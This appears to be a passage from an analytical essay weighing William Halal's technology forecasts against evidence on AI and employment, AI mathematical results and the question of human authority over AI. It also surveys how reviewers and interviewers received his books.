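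Total employment has not fallen either. It reached a record 670 million in May 2026, and the OECD expected it to keep growing through 2027, according to an OECD press release in DevelopmentAid's *OECD job markets stay strong as real wages lag behind* (2026).

The forecast that AI would replace 30% of routine knowledge work around 2025 is harder to score because it could mean that 30% of the jobs disappear or that AI does 30% of the tasks while people keep their jobs. Halal and colleagues listed it under a 30% decrease, which suggests they meant jobs. Surveys of employers show no job losses close to that size.

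Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that about 18% of firms in the US Census Bureau's business survey were using AI by late 2025. When the bureau asked how AI had affected total employment over the previous six months, 95.7% of the answers were "no change", and the rest divided almost evenly between increases and decreases. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three.

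The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, a brief from December 2026, also found no widespread displacement. The OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported the preliminary figures in *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* ("AI rarely leads to layoffs", 2026). Among employers that used AI, 39% had added staff in the past year and 11% had cut staff. Among employers that did not use AI, 12% had cut staff. These figures cannot show that AI is harmless to jobs, because the firms that adopted it may have been growing anyway.

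*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a Danish study, used monthly payroll records to compare each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind trend than at firms that had not adopted AI. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. The shortfall was 25% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% in others. The effect was still too small to show in national employment.

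AI appears to replace some workers as Kolber and Davies described, but far more slowly than they expected. Much of the loss is hard to see because it comes from jobs that firms never advertise rather than from dismissals. Polls of workers can also miss losses. A US poll in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) found that about 3% of workers had lost a job to AI and 6% had landed a role that AI created. But it questioned only people in work, so it left out anyone who had lost a job and not found another.

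One detail of the OECD survey gives Halal some support. According to Kommersant, 47% of employers that linked staff cuts to AI said beginners had suffered more than experienced staff. Most people get their professional judgment from experience, so employers may be keeping the people who have that judgment. But if they stop hiring beginners, fewer people will have the chance to acquire it.

The routine-work forecast has a six-year margin, so it could still come true by 2031. Read as a forecast about jobs, it had not come true by its central date. It may have been more accurate about tasks, but these surveys do not measure how much of the routine work AI now does.

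### Whether machines lack the ability

The idea that judgment will stay human can mean that machines can't exercise it, that people will prefer to get it from a person, or that people should keep the final say. In his essay, Halal switches freely between the first two claims, which need different evidence.

Mathematics now provides strong evidence against any general claim that machines lack imagination. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient method can improve even slightly on the standard approximations, assuming that the hardest problems of this kind have no efficient solution. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, wrote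 that this one "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and that it invents a completely new construction.

Most of the 372 AI results that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined in *On mass-produced math* were general proofs, which must cover every case. Only 78 were counterexamples, which AI could find by trying millions of cases until one breaks a conjecture.

When a computer multiplies two large square tables of numbers with n rows each, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to some power. In November, OpenAI's AI proved that the lowest possible power is exactly 9/4. The method taught in schools gives a power of 3, and Volker Strassen lowered it to about 2.81 in the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true value was 2. He had doubted that, but he had never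 expected a proof of any value above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in the field.

Halal granted that AI might solve hard problems, but he listed imagination among the things it cannot provide. A construction that specialists had missed for years is imaginative by any ordinary standard, so the proofs count against that claim. They are weaker evidence against his claim about purpose. Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems it was given. Deciding which problems deserve the effort is closer to what Halal means by vision, and these results do not test it.

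Some evidence also supports Halal's view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. They call these first results and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

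They separate work that is easy to check from work that is not, whereas Halal separates knowledge from what lies beyond it. AI now does very well at finding new mathematical constructions, which takes imagination but yields proofs a computer can check. It still does badly at planning long research projects, which takes a great deal of knowledge but yields plans that nobody can quickly check. Halal's distinction doesn't explain either result, but ease of checking does. It also gives a better reason to expect human judgment to last for a while, since nobody can quickly check whether a decision about a career or a war is wise. That could change if developers find good ways to train AI on tasks without clear answers.

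Values are a harder test, because a machine can express a value without caring about anything. At Anthropic, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analyzed hundreds of thousands of real conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, for *Values in the Wild*. They identified 3,307 distinct values in its answers. Transparency came up in many settings, but other values depended on the subject, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice. Claude usually supported the values users expressed, but it resisted some, including moral nihilism.

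The study shows that AI already gives many value judgments to people who ask for help. It does not show that Claude holds the values it expresses as a person would, or that its advice is wise. Halal might answer that these values come from human writing and trainers, but people also learn their values from others, and someone who wants marriage advice may not care where the adviser's values came from. If AI advice is good enough and nearly free, it could lower the price of human advice on such matters, contrary to what Halal expects.

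### Whether people will prefer a human

Halal wrote in 2016 that people "will always want a real person to provide human contact". This could be true even if machines did everything better. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, yet people still follow human championships.

As evidence, Halal says that universities, hospitals and research institutes are adding staff, but they could be doing so for other reasons, such as an aging population that needs more care. He also expected shoppers to accept a virtual salesperson. People evidently want a human for some services and are content with a machine for others, and price affects the choice. A patient may want a nurse at the bedside and still prefer that a machine read the scan. Such a patient values human company, which is different from human judgment. To forecast jobs from this preference, Halal would need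 to know which services people will pay extra to get from a person, and how much extra.

### Whether humans ought to keep the authority

The claim that people should have the final say does not depend on whether they make better decisions. An economist may understand taxes far better than most voters, but that doesn't give the economist the right to set them without a vote. Citizens have to live with the decision, and they need a way to remove whoever made it. The same reasoning applies to an AI that gives better advice than any minister or manager. Halal's "democratic enterprise" rests on the same principle, since employees and customers get a say whether or not they know more than the executives.

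The strongest argument against human authority over AI is that it can do serious harm. If an AI made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors, letting doctors overrule it at will could kill patients. But people can hand over particular decisions and keep the power to take them back. A hospital board that adopts an AI for diagnosis, reviews the results and can stop using it still has authority over it.

People gain little from that power if they cannot tell when to use it. Aaronson wrote the day after OpenAI's release that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by any human yet. A computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody understands, but a government that approved an AI's economic plan without understanding it would have no such check, and its approval could become a formality. Humans can keep authority over AI that surpasses them, but this requires people who know enough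 to question a recommendation and institutions that can reverse it.

But it would not produce the jobs that Halal expects. A few directors can approve decisions for a company of thousands, and voters are not paid to vote. Work that depends on values and judgment can employ a growing share of the workforce only if AI remains poor at supplying them or customers are willing to pay more for a human.

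## How reviewers received the books

Most responses to Halal's books that are easy to find online come from fellow futurists, his publishers and admiring interviewers. Academic journals may have published tougher reviews that a web search misses. Endorsements are weaker evidence than reviews by people with no stake in a book, who can check its claims and say where they fail. Publishers choose endorsements to sell copies and would leave out hostile ones. Interviews show what the author thinks, but they test his argument only when the host asks for evidence and questions the answer.

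### Reviews and endorsements of *Technology's Promise*

The futurist José Luis Cordeiro reviewed Halal's book for the Lifeboat Foundation, which works to protect humanity from dangerous technologies. He called it "really a masterpiece" and admired how Halal blended the panel's forecasts with his own ideas. He also liked the closing scenarios: "World Online" in 2010, "High-Tech Arrival" in 2020, "Crisis of Maturity" in 2030, and "Global Order" between 2040 and 2050. He did not ask how earlier forecasts had turned out, although Halal had surveyed experts since the early 1990s and some of the dates they predicted had probably passed by 2008.

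Cordeiro's one reservation was that he might be "more radical" than Halal about the speed of change. He thought the book gave too little space to Kurzweil's singularity and to the idea that technology could turn people into "posthumans". Halal's forecasts for planes, cars and space were already too early, so earlier dates would have made them even less accurate. Cordeiro's criticism holds up better for AI, which by 2026 was doing far more than the routine tasks Halal had expected.

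Cordeiro signed the review as a member of the Lifeboat Foundation's advisory board and mentions no role of his own in TechCast. The foundation's website was not a neutral place to publish, since it also carries an admiring biography of Halal, *Professor William E. Halal*.

A columnist for FleetOwner, a trade magazine for trucking companies, applied to trucking Halal's claim that the prevailing technology determines a society's work, institutions and values. The columnist wrote that fleet owners and technicians had replaced the wagon masters and blacksmiths of the 1880s, and that wireless communication was making rival firms more cooperative. The column called Halal's path forward "thoughtful, hopeful, plausible".

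These examples show that tools change jobs, which few people would dispute. But countries with the same trucks and radios have very different politics and labor laws, so the examples do not show that technology determines a society's values. The columnist also named hybrids among the technologies reshaping the industry, but did not ask how soon they would spread. TechCast had forecast this wrongly, and a trucking magazine was well placed to judge it.

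Palgrave Macmillan's page for Halal's book quotes the management journal *Long Range Planning*: "Probably the best, readable, tour of the technology-driven new world order." The publisher doesn't name the reviewer or give the issue or date. The quote doesn't show whether the reviewer doubted the forecasts, and a book can be an excellent overview even if many of its predicted dates are wrong.

The same page carries several endorsements. Edward Cornish, founder of the World Future Society, called TechCast "a powerful system for identifying changes in technology" and described the book as readable, authoritative and optimistic. Madhav Mehra, president of the World Council for Corporate Governance in London, called the book "a most daring, dazzling and defining book of our time" and praised its "convincing evidence", without specifying which evidence he meant. Michael Marien, who edited the digest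 *Future Survey*, wrote that no other book came "anywhere close".

Cornish and Marien knew the field well, which gives their praise some weight, but they were not outsiders. The World Future Society had published Halal's 2006 forecasts in its magazine, *The Futurist*. Halal has also served on one of the society's advisory boards, according to *Prof William Halal*, the Scientific and Medical Network's notice for his January 2022 talk. Marien later worked with Halal on the Global MegaCrisis.

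Some of the sharpest questions about the book came from a local environmental radio program in California. *Ecotopia #13 The Promise of Technology* (Stephen, 2008) lists what the hosts planned to ask Halal. They planned to begin with the biblical threat to throw false prophets into a burning lake, then ask how he made his predictions accurate. They also wanted to ask why TechCast seemed comfortable with nuclear power when many environmentalists were not, and whether people had enough self-discipline to use cleaner technology instead of pumping oil until it was gone. Halal took up this last question in *Beyond Knowledge*.

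### Responses to *Beyond Knowledge*

David Gurteen, a British specialist in knowledge management, saw much in common between Halal's work and his own. But in *Gurteen Knowledge Letter Issue 260*, Gurteen (2022) wrote that he had never been "overly comfortable" with the word "consciousness", and less so with "collective", "higher" or "global" in front of it. He preferred to call the coming age "Enlightenment 2.0". He then tried to define the terms on his website, Conversational Leadership, and was pleased to find that they need not sound "new-agey". In the process he came to agree with Halal that creating a better world depends largely on perceiving it differently.

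Gurteen accepts much less than Halal claims, calling the Age of Consciousness "a vision or prediction rather than an established historical transition". In his essay for Conversational Leadership, he defines global consciousness as the ability and willingness to understand one's place in a connected world and to act with shared responsibilities in mind. Halal's "consciousness" also includes hatred and delusion, so he can date the new age from the "post-factual" turmoil of about 2020. Under Gurteen's definition, that turmoil would count against the claim that a new age had begun.

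Gurteen warns that greater connection does not necessarily produce greater understanding, and that greater awareness does not necessarily make anyone wiser or kinder. Halal's argument that today's digital networks can lead to a mature world depends on both of these links.

Gurteen also discusses a model by the writer Richard Barrett, in which human awareness widens through seven worldviews, from the clan to all of humanity. He treats it as one way to interpret history, because societies have not all followed the same sequence. Although Gurteen doesn't say so, the point also applies to Halal's Life Cycle of Evolution, which divides history into seven stages in a fixed order.

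Gurteen distinguishes his subject from the Global Consciousness Project, whose researchers look for signs that mass attention or emotion affects random number generators. He notes that no generally accepted evidence supports such an effect. Halal lists parapsychology among the higher functions of the mind, so Gurteen accepts only a secular version of Halal's idea.

David Lorimer's 2022 interview with Halal for The Visioneers was much friendlier. Lorimer chairs the Galileo Commission, which wants a science of consciousness that goes beyond materialism, according to the Scientific and Medical Network's *David Lorimer* (2025). Commonweal's *David Lorimer and Michael Lerner* (2021) mentions that The Visioneers gave Lorimer an award in 2020. Halal accepted one in the same episode as the interview. He also named Lorimer among the people he hoped to bring together on a planned website about global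 consciousness.

Lorimer raised one real obstacle, that the short-term profit system traps many executives who would like to change it. But he did not challenge Halal's factual claims. Halal said that more than half the world, maybe two-thirds, had risen up in outrage at Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and called this "a wonderful prelude to global consciousness". He was not far off if we count governments, since 141 of the 193 members of the United Nations voted to condemn the invasion in March 2022. But China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people, abstained. Opposing an invasion also doesn't require a new outlook, since dozens of countries joined a coalition against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, thirty years before Halal's new age began.

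In his acceptance speech, Halal cited a survey in which 56% of people thought humanity was doomed. The figure matches the result of a 2021 survey about climate change that covered only people aged 16 to 25.

Lorimer also said that there is "really only one life and one consciousness", which everyone expresses, and Halal answered "Exactly". This claim goes far beyond what Halal's argument needs, and it fits badly with his definition of spirituality in the same interview, which leaves out supernatural powers. Lorimer did not ask him which he meant.

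Other hosts adopted Halal's conclusion before he had argued for it. The notes for Conscious Talk's *Bill Halal* include the claim that "we need a new global consciousness" to survive, and The Mike Fallat Continuum's *#297* promises "profound insights and groundbreaking ideas". On its page for the Lorimer interview, The Visioneers quotes the futurist Hazel Henderson, who called the book "a highly original exploration of the next stage in human evolution", taking it for granted that there is a next stage.

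Some of the hosts' confidence rested on Halal's reputation, which they exaggerated. The Visioneers introduced him as one of the top 100 futurists "in the world today". The claim appears to come from a list of the 100 most influential futurists in Macmillan's *Encyclopedia of the Future*, published in 1996, 25 years before *Beyond Knowledge*. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, that list also includes H. G. Wells and Leonardo da Vinci, so it cannot be a ranking of living futurists. EIN Presswire credited Halal with predicting the COVID-19 pandemic. Many epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic, so to assess his prediction a reviewer would need to know what he forecast and when.

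### What persuaded reviewers and what they left untested

Admirers of *Technology's Promise* liked its range and hopefulness, and the expert panel gave them a reason to trust its forecast dates. *Beyond Knowledge* appealed to people who already believed that technology had advanced faster than wisdom. Lorimer opened his interview with a 1975 remark by the historian Arnold Toynbee that humanity had never been spiritually adequate to its material power. Gurteen calls this gap one of the great challenges of our time.

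This supports Halal's view that people need to change, but it is not evidence that they are about to. If the gap has existed as long as humans have, as Toynbee thought, its existence today does not show that a new age is starting.

Cordeiro, FleetOwner's columnist, Gurteen and Lorimer did not compare TechCast's forecasts with events. This was understandable in 2008, when most of the dates in *Technology's Promise* still lay ahead. By 2022 a reviewer could have scored everything forecast for 2020 or earlier. That check would have mattered because Halal was using TechCast's reputation to support a much bolder prediction. The National Academies' committee had examined TechCast's design but not its accuracy.

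Lorimer's co-hosts presented the Life Cycle of Evolution as a "scientific discovery", and Lorimer did not ask Halal how he had chosen the stages or the reference date. Neither Gurteen nor Lorimer asked whether AI might supply values and judgment as well as knowledge. Kolber and Davies had already asked Halal a version of that question in 2016.

### Leonhard's challenge

Gerd Leonhard, a futurist and speaker based in Zurich, challenged Halal's optimism in a conversation about *One World?*. He calls Halal a friend and shares his view that ethics and purpose matter more as machines become more capable. But in *Bill Halal Gerd Leonhard Podcast on AI and Consciousness*, Leonhard (2026) writes that growing up is "hardly guaranteed". He asks whether people can develop the wisdom, institutions and collective will to govern AI before its power overwhelms them. He argues that good intentions are not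 enough when AI agents can influence financial systems, critical infrastructure and decisions affecting millions of people. He wants rules that limit AI and hold someone responsible for what it does, and he thinks people must decide which choices to keep for themselves.

Halal does not claim that success is guaranteed. In 2022 he told The Visioneers that the world was "teetering on a knife edge between maturity and disaster", though he also said that life "rarely fails". He estimates a 65% chance that global consciousness will arrive by 2033.

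Halal said in the same interview that solutions to the world's problems exist but that "faulty consciousness" has kept people from adopting them. If he is right, strong rules on AI may have to wait for a change in outlook, which he does not expect until about 2033. Leonhard worries that AI may become too powerful to control before then.

Rules do not always have to wait. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave even governments that cared little about the planet a reason to join. AI is a harder case because governments see it as a source of wealth and military power that they cannot easily replace, whereas a small number of companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals and could develop substitutes.

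Halal could accept much of this, because he also thinks institutions are the most powerful means of changing opinion. If a law made AI companies report accidents and pay for harm, their managers might learn to be careful, whatever they believed when it passed. But Halal puts more hope in the "democratic enterprise" than in regulation. Leonhard's objection is strongest here, because employees and customers may both gain from a risky AI system, while the people it harms may live in another country and have no say in how the company is run.
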